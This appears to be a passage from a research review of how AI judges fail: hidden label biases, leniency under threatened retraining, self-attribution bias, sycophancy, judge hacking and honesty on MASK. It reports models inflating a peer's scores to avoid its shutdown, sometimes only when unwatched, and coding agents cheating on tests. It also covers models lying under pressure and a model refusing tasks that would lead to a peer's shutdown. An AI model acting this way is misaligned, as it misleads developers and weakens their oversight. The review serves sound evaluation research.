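| Judge | Shift towards "new" (points) | Explanations that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" (points) | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
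| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Averaged over all the labels, the shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual explanations, and the acknowledgment rates were about 2% and 10%. Gender had no consistent effect, and no explanation mentioned it.

The paper's title overstates the result, because some judges did mention the labels when comparing factual explanations. Qwen3 referred to the date in 57% of its explanations and to education in 76%. It also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46%, although that label had little effect on its verdicts. Explanations are therefore a poor guide to what caused a verdict, since they can mention labels that had little effect as well as omit ones that mattered.

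The acknowledgment rate counts every explanation, including those for verdicts that the label did not change. If a label decides 30% of the verdicts, a perfectly candid judge would need to mention it only in those, so a rate well below 100% doesn't show that a judge is leaving out the label's influence. This can't explain a rate of 0% alongside a shift of 71 points. Some of the influence may also be reasonable, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could well be out of date, but that defence is much weaker for stories.

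These results fit best with a bias that the judges can't report. The prompt asked for the choice before the explanation, so the explanation played no part in the choice. The judge also never saw the same pair with the labels reversed within one conversation, and that comparison is how the researchers found the bias. Evidence of concealment would have to show that the judges could tell that a label had swayed them, and Marioriyad and colleagues did not ask whether they could. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

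GPT-4o favoured factual explanations labelled "expert" over those from an "unknown" source by 18 points and never mentioned the label. A model trained against a judge with this bias could learn to claim expertise in its answers, whether or not the judge can detect the bias. A developer reading the judge's explanations would find praise for clarity and completeness, with no mention of the claimed expertise.

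## Which circumstances make a judge more lenient than its own assessment?

None of the three studies of current judges varied the consequences of a verdict. Other researchers have varied the consequences, the apparent author of an answer, or a user's claims about it, while keeping the answer the same, so any change in the verdict comes from something other than the answer. These experiments treat the verdict in the plainest setting as the judge's own assessment. This is only an approximation, because a plain prompt also influences the judge, and the more lenient verdict is sometimes the better one.

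### Telling the judge what a low score will do

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges go easier on a model when a low score would harm it. Before any judging began, they assembled 1,520 answers to questions from two safety benchmarks (HarmBench and WildGuard) and one general benchmark (MT-Bench). Some answers were sound, some were openly harmful, some were refusals, and some were misleading or subtly harmful. One misleading answer accurately described household chemicals that react dangerously but omitted the safety advice.

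Three judges labelled every answer "safe" or "unsafe" under four system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The neutral prompt tells the judge only that it is a helpful assistant. Of the other three, one adds that models with consistently low scores will be retrained, another that such models will be permanently removed from service, and the third that models with consistently high scores will be released to millions of users. The table gives the share of misleading answers that each judge labelled unsafe.

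| Judge and benchmark | Neutral | Retraining | Removal | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B), WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
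| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

On HarmBench, the share fell in all nine comparisons, by 7% to 30% of its neutral value. The largest fall, from 33.1% to 23.3%, is about 15 answers out of 150. On WildGuard the results were mixed, and only DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient under all three statements.

Gupta and colleagues report leniency in 58 of 72 comparisons, counting ties as lenient. Each comparison covers one judge, one kind of answer, one added statement and one of the two safety benchmarks. Their detailed results show 46 falls (30 on HarmBench and 16 on WildGuard), 10 ties and 16 rises, so falls and ties total 56, not 58. They calculate a probability below one in 1,000 that so many comparisons would point the same way by chance, but the calculation treats the comparisons as independent. The three statements share one neutral run for each judge and set of answers,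 so if that run happened to be strict, the judge would look more lenient with all three.

The judges also labelled fewer sound answers unsafe on HarmBench, so part of the change is a general shift away from the "unsafe" label. That shift alone could make a judge better or worse. However, in eight of the nine HarmBench comparisons, the rates at which a judge flagged misleading and sound answers moved closer together, so the judges also became worse at telling the two apart.

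The researchers had expected the prospect of wide deployment to make judges stricter, because that statement attaches a reward to high scores, whereas the other two attach a penalty to low ones. They suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes are high. A judge that favoured the model under evaluation would also be lenient in all three cases, since a high score gets that model deployed. But on MT-Bench all three judges labelled more refusals unsafe under every statement, which doesn't fit this explanation. A third possibility is that any extra text about the evaluation shifts the verdicts. The experiment had no prompt that described the evaluation without mentioning consequences, so it can't separate these explanations.

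DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for signs that the judge had considered the stakes, found none in 4,560 judgments, and concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. The search looked for fixed words and phrases, so it would have missed many paraphrases. Those included "consequence" and "production", which are common in discussions of dangerous chemicals or weapons. It is hard to believe that thousands of such discussions contained neither word, so the search may not have worked as intended. The detailed results for this judge also cover only 9 to 13 of the 80 answers of each listed kind on MT-Bench, although the paper reports a usable verdict for every answer. Someone needs to read a sample of the reasoning before anyone relies on this result.

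### Higher marks for a fellow model

Stronger evidence that judges act on the consequences of their assessments comes from experiments at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, which Kahn (2026) described in the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. The researchers placed seven models in scenarios at a fictional AI company. In some scenarios, one model had to evaluate another's performance, and accurate marks would have led to the other model's shutdown. The instructions didn't mention protecting the other model, and the evaluator learned about its relationship with that model from documents it read during the task.

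Some models raised the scores of weak performers just enough to keep them above the shutdown threshold. The researchers gave the models a place to write down their reasoning and told them nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, noting that this would lift the score over the threshold. In some cases, a model changed the scores only when it believed nobody was watching.

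This behaviour is much closer to concealment than anything in the studies of biased or lossy verdicts, because the judge's written reasoning shows that it recognised the wrong answers, and its marks depended on who it thought would see them. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, which leaves a developer without marks but doesn't mislead them.

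Kahn gives no separate rate for score inflation, so the size of the effect is unclear. The scenario may also have prompted the behaviour, since a story about a trusted partner and a shutdown threshold resembles much fiction. The researchers' possible explanations include role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training, but Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that her team doesn't know the cause.

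Google DeepMind had raised a related objection to earlier experiments in which models tried to prevent their own shutdown. It found that the behaviour almost disappeared when researchers removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language, which answers DeepMind's objection but not the concern about the story itself. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, by Yang, describes a separate experiment in which models protected their peers, but it measured shutdown decisions, not scores. A clearer test of score inflation would give these models a fixed set of answers and vary only what happens to the model that wrote them.

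### When the judge wrote the answer

Developers often ask a model to check its own work, such as code it has just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own.

In the neutral format, the researchers started a new conversation and put the code in the user's message, with a request to rate it. In the other formats, the code appeared in the assistant's message, and the model rated it either in that same message or after a follow-up request from the user.

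In one experiment, GPT-5 rated its own patches (proposed changes to existing software), and the software's tests showed which patches worked. In the neutral format, a working patch almost always received a higher rating than a faulty one (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn and to 0.89 when it appeared in the same response as the rating. Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so the bias was largest where accuracy mattered most.

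In one safety experiment, the researchers hid comments in code files that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, the models were five times as likely to approve these patches when the patches appeared as their own work. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral format and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

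When the researchers kept the neutral format and told the model that it, or another model, had written the code, the average ratings usually differed by less than half a point out of ten. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when the code in the assistant's turn came from a different model, so both the code's position and its real origin matter. Having the model reason for longer before rating the code didn't reliably reduce the bias.

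The bias did not appear in every test. In a test with essays and ethical scenarios that the models had not written, seven of the ten models were on average harsher when the text was presented as their own. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long sessions of real work is unknown.

The ratings don't show whether a model that finds the fault in a new conversation also recognises it when rating the code as its own work, or just doesn't examine the work again. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendency to defend choices they have made, and point out that it can look like collusion between a model and its monitor without any intention to deceive. In either case, a developer can avoid the problem by copying the code into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. A developer who keeps the original format has to test the judge on the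 judge's own code. A test on another model's code would have missed the problem, since Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC was 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in the self-attributing formats.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

An older claim is that judges favour their own answers even when nothing shows who wrote them. The evidence is that a judge choosing between its own answer and another model's picks its own too often. But Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it finds the mistake convincing. It might find the same mistake convincing in another model's answer.

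Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model and sets it against the same rival:

excess self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

For tasks without a checkable answer, such as summaries, an answer counts as "wrong" if a panel of other models, or one stronger model, ranked it below the rival's. The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 16 models and nine datasets. Each result they checked covered one judge on one dataset. Only 51% of these results remained statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. On average, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the original method measured exceeded the control.

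That average conceals large differences between judges. The table shows some of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Judge | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 |
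| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 0.9 |

Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B look similar in the first column, before the control, but very different after it. A developer who relied on the first column might try to correct the smaller model's self-preference, which barely exists. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 49% of the time, but its excess after the control was −18 points, so it was more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for its own.

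Roytburg and colleagues also checked an earlier finding that asking a judge to reason step by step reduces self-preference. With the control in place, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased. The control is imperfect because two answers can both be wrong without being equally wrong. Comparing only answers with the same mistake gave similar but statistically noisier results.

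This criticism does not apply to the central experiments of Khullar and colleagues, because they compared ratings of the same text in different positions. The fact that the same model wrote both the answer and the verdict is therefore not enough to predict a bias. It matters more whether the answer is presented as the judge's earlier work in the same conversation.

### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

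The best-studied mechanism is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim. It matters for judging because the material a judge receives often includes someone's opinion of the answer. For example, a developer might submit Java's binary search with the comment "I believe this function is correct. Am I right?" A judge that would otherwise explain the overflow bug might then agree that the function is correct.

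Two accounts of what happens inside the model disagree about whether it registers the mistake. According to *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the preference for the right answer never forms. The researchers gave seven models, most with 7 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from MMLU along with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B was always wrong. On average the models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time, a rate that includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. Claiming to be a beginner or an expert changed a model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points, but "I believe" produced 13.6% more agreement on average than "they believe".

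To follow how the answer forms, Wang and colleagues applied the model's final output step to each layer in turn, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did with judges. This gives every option a raw score, l, at every layer, which they rescaled as

DS(x) = (l_x − lowest l) / (highest l − lowest l)

An option with a DS of 1 is the one the model would choose if it stopped at that layer, and an option with a DS of 0 is its least favoured. When the prompt contained no opinion, Llama 3.1 8B began to clearly favour the right answer at around layers 16 to 19 of 32. When the prompt included the user's opinion, the right answer never gained a strong lead, and by about layer 19 the model favoured the user's answer instead.

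In another experiment, copying activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. This shows that the copied activations control the answer. But they came from the last layer, where the answer is nearly complete, so the result is weak evidence of how the model arrived at it.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that the model registers the error and then overrides it. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve open-weight models by how much their output changed between true and false content. The ranking was done in two situations: one where the model assessed a statement on its own as true or false, and one where a user stated a belief and asked "Am I correct?" In every model, many of the same heads ranked highly in both situations. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the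 same, when chance would give about one.

Silencing those 13 heads raised Gemma's agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, which normally helps the model resist agreeing. In three models, a probe trained to detect mistaken users also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, but in the smallest model the AUROC was only 0.61.

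The training experiments support the idea of a signal separate from behaviour. Pandey trained Mistral 7B to disagree with mistaken users, which cut its agreement with them from 28% to 2%, but the probe's AUROC only moved from 0.844 to 0.836. In Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models, training had instead made the verdicts worse, but a probe could still tell the puzzles apart.

Some of Pandey's other results fit the title less well. The signal is an average over all prompts with a mistaken user, including those where the model resisted (the majority for Gemma), so it doesn't show that the signal was present when the model gave in. If silencing the heads leaves Gemma's accuracy on isolated statements intact, Gemma must also be able to recognise false statements without them. In Qwen3 8B, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points instead of raising it, and accuracy on isolated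 statements was 50% before and after, no better than guessing. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, replacing the heads' output with its average had no clear effect, although removing the associated direction from the activations increased agreement.

Pandey also looked for the layer where the override happens by applying the output step to earlier layers. In Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the difference between prompts where the model resisted and prompts where it gave in was largest before the last layer and then shrank. In Llama 3.1 70B it was largest at the last layer, with no sign of a late reversal. Even in the smaller models, a difference between two groups of prompts does not show that the model ever favoured the right answer on the prompts where it gave in.

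### What would decide between the two accounts

The accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues measured which answer the model favoured, and Pandey measured whether its activations differ when the user is wrong. The activations could differ early on without the model ever coming to favour the right answer. The tasks also differed: one asked for a letter and the other for a yes or no.

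A direct test would make both measurements on one model with one set of questions. Llama 3.1 8B would be a natural choice because it appears in both studies. Researchers would keep only the questions that the model answers correctly without being given an opinion, then add a mistaken opinion and separate the prompts on which the model gives in from those on which it resists. A probe trained on isolated statements about other subjects would show whether the error signal is as strong when the model gives in as when it resists. If it is, Pandey is right about those prompts. If it is weak or missing, the model did not register the error, and the account in which the right preference never forms is closer to the truth.

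The probe could detect a signal that the model doesn't use, so the researchers would also need to test what happens when they change the signal. They could copy the error signal from a run without the opinion into a run where the model's answer follows the opinion, at a layer before any preference appears. If the signal was missing from the second run, the copy should restore the right answer. If it was already there at full strength, the copy should change little, and the problem must be in the later steps that turn the signal into an answer.

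The difference determines which check would catch a judge that agrees with a mistaken comment. If the judge detects the bug, a probe on its activations could flag it during judging. If the comment keeps the judge from detecting the bug, the probe would find nothing, and a developer would have to submit the program again without the comment. Both studies tested models that were answering users, not judging other models' outputs, so developers would need to repeat the test with judging prompts. Removing opinions from the judge's input should help in either case.

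## Does a more capable judge report flaws more reliably?

The share of bad outputs that a judge flags depends mostly on q·h, where q is the share whose flaws it recognises and h is the share of those that it reports. Replacing the judge with a more capable model should raise q, but it could leave h unchanged or lower it. Most comparisons of weaker and stronger judges record only verdicts, so they measure q·h but not q or h separately.

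### Catching programs that cheat

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with some of the tests. An agent could cheat by copying the expected outputs into its program or by editing the tests. Each judge received a problem and an agent's final program, and classified the program as reward hacking, a heuristic (a shortcut that works only on some inputs) or a legitimate attempt. People reviewed the programs that a judge or an automatic check had flagged. The table covers 145 problems that the researchers call unambiguous, meaning that their tests accept every right answer.

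| Judge | Programs wrongly flagged | Cheating programs missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-5 raised one false alarm, when it mistook a legitimate program for a heuristic because the code contained an adjustable parameter. The judges also had an advantage over further testing, because three of the agents' shortcuts passed even a set of hidden tests.

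The evidence for improvement since GPT-3.5 comes from very few cases. Gabor and colleagues count 12 cheating programs in the whole dataset, and their figures for each agent imply that only about four of these were on unambiguous problems. GPT-3.5 apparently missed all four, while GPT-5 and two older models caught them all, so the test can't rank the better judges. The researchers checked only a sample of the unflagged programs, and a trick that got past every judge and automatic check would probably not be counted as a miss.

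On the nine ambiguous problems, where some tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, GPT-5 missed two cheating programs. Both were for a problem with a wrong test case, and each program gave the wrong answer that the test expected. The judges couldn't see the tests, so the programs may have looked like ordinary mistakes. A more capable judge would lack the same information.

The conditions also favoured reporting, because the prompt listed the kinds of cheating to look for and gave the judge no reason to be lenient, and no agent had trained against the judge. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in larger codebases with more complex goals.

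### Judges that an optimizer trains against

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, the optimizers, on school mathematics. They had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A judge model saw each problem and a worked solution, but not the right answer. The prompt asked it whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". Wang tested 12 pairings of optimizer and judge, using eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

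The judges accepted more and more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this, but no optimizer's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 4 percentage points. The strongest judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. When Wang rewarded the larger optimizer for right answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points. The smaller optimizer made no clear progress even with that reward, so the judges can't be the reason its accuracy stayed flat.

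Wang measures how deeply an optimizer exploits a judge by the fooled fraction,

f = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀)

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FPR₀ is that share before training. A value of 0 means that the judge is no worse than at the start, and 1 means that it accepts every wrong answer. The table gives f late in training (steps 101 to 150) for the smaller optimizer.

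| Judge family | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 | | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.99 | | 0.85 |

Within each family, the optimizer exploited the larger judge less deeply. But the depth of exploitation ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 across the three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so size is a poor guide for choosing between families. Even Qwen2.5 7B, the least exploited of the three, went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%.

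There are two possible reasons why larger judges did better. The judge's own skill may matter, or the important thing may be how far its skill exceeds the optimizer's. Wang measures the judge's skill by its AUROC before training and defines the gap as

gap = logit(judge's AUROC) − logit(optimizer's accuracy), with logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x))

Over the 12 combinations, f had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's skill and −0.30 with the gap. Wang used only two optimizers, so the gap's second term takes only two values and the gap rises and falls almost in step with the judge's skill. With so few combinations, the true difference between the correlations could be zero, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

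A wider gap between optimizer and judge did not slow exploitation in Wang's comparison. The gap was 2.40 for the 0.5-billion optimizer with a 3-billion judge and 1.49 for the 1.5-billion optimizer with a 7-billion judge, yet the smaller optimizer reached f = 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. Wang chose this comparison before running it, but it is one pair, with four runs on each side.

These results don't show whether the larger judges recognised more errors or reported more of those they recognised. The judges answered in one word, without reasoning, and Wang did not ask them neutral questions about the same solutions. Checking a sum is easier for a larger model, so better recognition is the more likely explanation.

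### Accuracy rises with scale and honesty does not

The MASK benchmark tests models acting as ordinary assistants, not as judges. For each item, Ren and colleagues first give the model a prompt that pressures it to state something false, such as a request for a press statement that needs a convenient statistic. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions on related details. If the neutral answers disagree, they treat the model as having no belief about that item.

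A second model converts every response into a value for the fact in question, for example "above 5%" or "not above 5%" for the US poverty rate in 2020. A program then compares the values, and the honesty score is the share of items on which the statement made under pressure does not contradict the belief. On 150 examples, this process matched human labels 86.4% of the time.

Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but also to lie more often. The rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

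Part of the second result comes from how the score works. Evasive answers and items without a stable belief both count as not lying, and larger models answer the neutral questions consistently more often. Suppose a small model has a stable belief on 60% of the items and a large one on 90%, and each lies on 40% of the items where it has one. The small model lies on 24% of all items and scores 76%, while the large one lies on 36% and scores 64%, though they are equally honest about what they believe. Other versions of the score weaken the negative correlation without reversing it, so the safer conclusion is that honesty did not improve with scale.

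The models do seem to recognise when they are lying. When the researchers asked GPT-4o a follow-up question that removed the pressure, its account of whether it had lied agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. If judges behave in the same way, more training compute would raise q but not h. However, MASK puts models under heavier pressure than a plain judging prompt does, and the compute comparison only covers models from early 2025 or earlier.

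Scores from 2026 differ widely between models, and size does not explain the differences. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's coding model Code World Model scored about 45%, close to most of the models it was compared with, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes a run of MASK on 12 models that process both images and text, in which GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini both scored high. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a similar test in which honesty varied even among models of similar size and accuracy.

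A model's honesty can also change while its size stays fixed. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.6% on MASK. Three ways of adding an "honesty" direction to its activations raised its score to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

A judge that scores high on MASK, which tests whether a model resists pressure to lie, can still leave problems out of its verdicts. In Xu's experiment with conflicting evidence, gpt-oss-120b picked a side more often than any of the other three newer judges. It may not have recognised the conflicts, and MASK doesn't count a statement as a lie when the model has no stable belief about the fact.

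Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the effect of scale by the effort needed to correct a fault. The effort for a model of size N is

B(N) = a·N^α

where B might be the computing power needed to bring a model's false answers below a fixed rate. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model does. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was about −0.05 for false answers, so correcting a large model took no more computing power than correcting a small one. For sycophancy it was 0.83 to 0.89, with too much uncertainty to say whether it is below 1. These were two-choice questions and a light form of fine-tuning, so the exponents may not apply to judges.

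In a table of earlier findings, Canale lists honesty as flat while accuracy rises with model size. For deception, the only improvement with size in the table depends on a lie detector overseeing the model. Most of the findings compare only two to five sizes from one model family.

### Judges that overrule the answer key

Developers can make up for a judge's ignorance by giving it the right answer. This works only if the judge uses that answer, and a more knowledgeable judge may be less likely to. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on factual questions after replacing the reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with an unrelated person. The judge had to mark a response correct if it agreed with the reference, even when the reference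 was wrong.

Each reference appeared with one response that matched it and one that didn't. A judge that always followed the reference would score 100%. A judge that ignored a false reference and relied on its own knowledge would score 0%, because it would reject the matching response and accept the other. The table gives the results for SciQ, a set of science questions, when the reference was replaced with another answer taken at random from the set. The judges did worse on SciQ than on the other three datasets.

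| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Further tests link the failure to what the judge already knows. The judge's accuracy hardly fell when Lee and colleagues used its own mistaken answer as the false reference. Accuracy fell more when the replacement was a famous person, and less on questions about facts that change quickly, where a judge is likely to be less sure of its own answer.

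The researchers conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable. This holds for the open model families they compared, where Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 30B lost more accuracy than much smaller models from the same families. But some more capable models were less vulnerable. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and the thinking version of Qwen3 30B, which reasons at length before answering, lost far less than the ordinary version of the same size. The improvement probably comes from how the newer models learned to reason, because asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss on the science questions from 49 to 66 points.

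In this failure, unlike in a reporting gap, the judge bases its verdict on what it believes about the goalkeeper, although the developer wanted to know whether the response matches the reference. This does little harm if the reference is wrong by accident. But if the reference contains a fact that changed after the judge's training, the judge will reject up-to-date answers and reward stale ones.

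### A mistake that the judge also makes

In MASK, the model's neutral answers show that it believes something other than what it reports. But a judge may also describe a bug accurately and pass it because it does not think the behaviour is wrong. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) gives an example. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 12 rounds of eight programs to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that (1, 2) and (2, 3) become (1, 3). The evaluator's score gave equal weight to the pass rate on visible tests and the mark from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two best programs from each round were the starting point for the next.

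The winning program also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch. The visible tests did not include such a case, but a separate set that the search could not use did. In the first run, 90 of 96 programs got a high score from the evaluator and failed the separate tests, and in a second run 93 did. The judge quoted the faulty line, explained that it merges (1, 2) and (3, 4), and gave this as a reason for a perfect mark.

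A developer reading that explanation might conclude that the judge saw the bug and chose to pass it, so Gozel tested this by asking the judge to solve the task itself. Opus 4.8 succeeded in one of three attempts, and its own programs contained versions of the same mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, succeeded in all three. When Haiku was the judge, only 4 of 96 programs earned a high score but failed the separate tests.

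Opus 4.8 most likely misunderstood what "touching" means. It solved the task correctly once, so it may have had some of the necessary information, but its answers were too inconsistent to count as a belief under MASK's rule. This is a capability failure that looks like dishonesty. It also shows that general capability can be a poor guide to capability on a particular task, although each judge made only three attempts, which is very little evidence.

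Gozel tested a defence called commit-first judging, in which the judge solves the task before it sees the candidate answer and accepts the candidate only if the two match. In earlier work by Zhou that Gozel cites, judges that reasoned step by step with the candidate in view accepted 72% of wrong answers, and commit-first judging cut this to about 1%. Gozel examined 24 relevant default configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None used commit-first judging, and nine used step-by-step reasoning with the candidate in view.

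With commit-first judging on the interval task, no program in either run earned a high score while failing the separate tests. On a second task, parsing durations written as text, commit-first judging increased the number of undeserved high scores from 37 and 41 under the ordinary judge to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted some badly formed input and passed only two-thirds of the separate tests. In one run, the programs ended with exactly that pass rate, while the evaluator's score was 0.99.

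Commit-first judging therefore stops the candidate from influencing the judge, but the judge then grades against its own solution, including any mistakes. The method's success on the interval task may have involved some luck. If Opus 4.8 solves that task only one time in three, the chance that it starts two runs with a correct solution is about one in nine. A developer can test for this weakness by asking the judge to solve each task several times and running its solutions against tests it has not seen. This is cheap, as Gozel's tests of the two judges cost pennies.

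### Telling that an answer is bad and explaining why

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI compared models' ability to recognise flaws with their ability to report them. They trained models of five sizes to write an answer (generation), decide whether an answer has a flaw (discrimination), and point the flaw out in writing (critique). The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story.

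To compare the abilities on one scale, the researchers had the model write two answers and used each ability to choose between them. For discrimination, they chose the answer that the model rated less likely to be flawed. For critique, the model criticised both answers, and they chose the one whose critique people found less serious. A random choice wins half of its comparisons with another answer from the same model. A perfect choice among N answers wins 1 − 1/(2N) of its comparisons, which is 75% for two answers.

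If discrimination picks better answers than critique does, the model can recognise a bad answer without being able, or inclined, to say what is wrong with it. This resembles a reporting gap, but a critique has to explain the flaw in a way that persuades people, which is harder than answering "buggy".

On summaries, larger models were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise, but discrimination stayed ahead of critique by about the same amount at every model size. On artificial tasks, discrimination was ahead on logic puzzles, while critique was ahead on addition and a reading-comprehension task. The gap may have shrunk on most of these tasks as the models grew.

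Some of the gap on summaries may not come from knowledge of particular flaws. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that this labeller's summaries tend to be poor. People check each critique, which helps the critique method and may partly explain the negative gaps. The models studied are far weaker than current ones, so the study's lasting value is its method. A developer could apply it to a current judge by comparing the answers selected by its scores with those selected by its written objections.

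### When the judge is a copy of the optimizer

Developers may use the same model to write answers and to judge them. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write, judge and critique answers, so they expected the critic to be able to recognise any mistake that the writer could. Their models could usually choose the better of two of their own answers, so a judge that is a copy of the writer can recognise some of the writer's errors. These are likely to include careless slips that the model makes on one attempt and avoids on the next.

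A copy is much less likely to recognise an error that comes from a misconception, because it has the same misconception. Suppose an optimizer writes 100 faulty programs, 80 with slips and 20 with a bug that it takes for correct behaviour, and a copy flags only the 80 with slips. At the start, q is 0.8. If training on these verdicts removes the slips, every remaining faulty program has the bug, and q falls to 0 although the judge hasn't changed. Training can push an optimizer towards any judge's blind spots, but when the judge is a copy, the optimizer already makes the mistakes that the judge misses.

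Wang's experiment includes a pair close to this case. The judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the larger optimizer came from the same base model and solved almost the same share of problems, 60.5% and 61%. When the judge had to answer in one word, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 56% to 98% during training. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the share rose from 22% to 54%. According to Wang, Zhou trained models against their own judgments and also found that pass rates rose while accuracy stayed flat.

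The two models may also share incentives. If training taught the optimizer to prefer confident answers to admissions of doubt, the copy probably has the same preference and will mark accordingly. If a judge is lenient towards models that a low score would harm, it could be lenient towards a copy of itself too. It is harder to predict whether the copy would report a deliberate exploit. The copy has the knowledge used to devise the exploit, but it doesn't see the optimizer's reasoning and might share whatever disposition led the optimizer to use it. None of these experiments tested this case.

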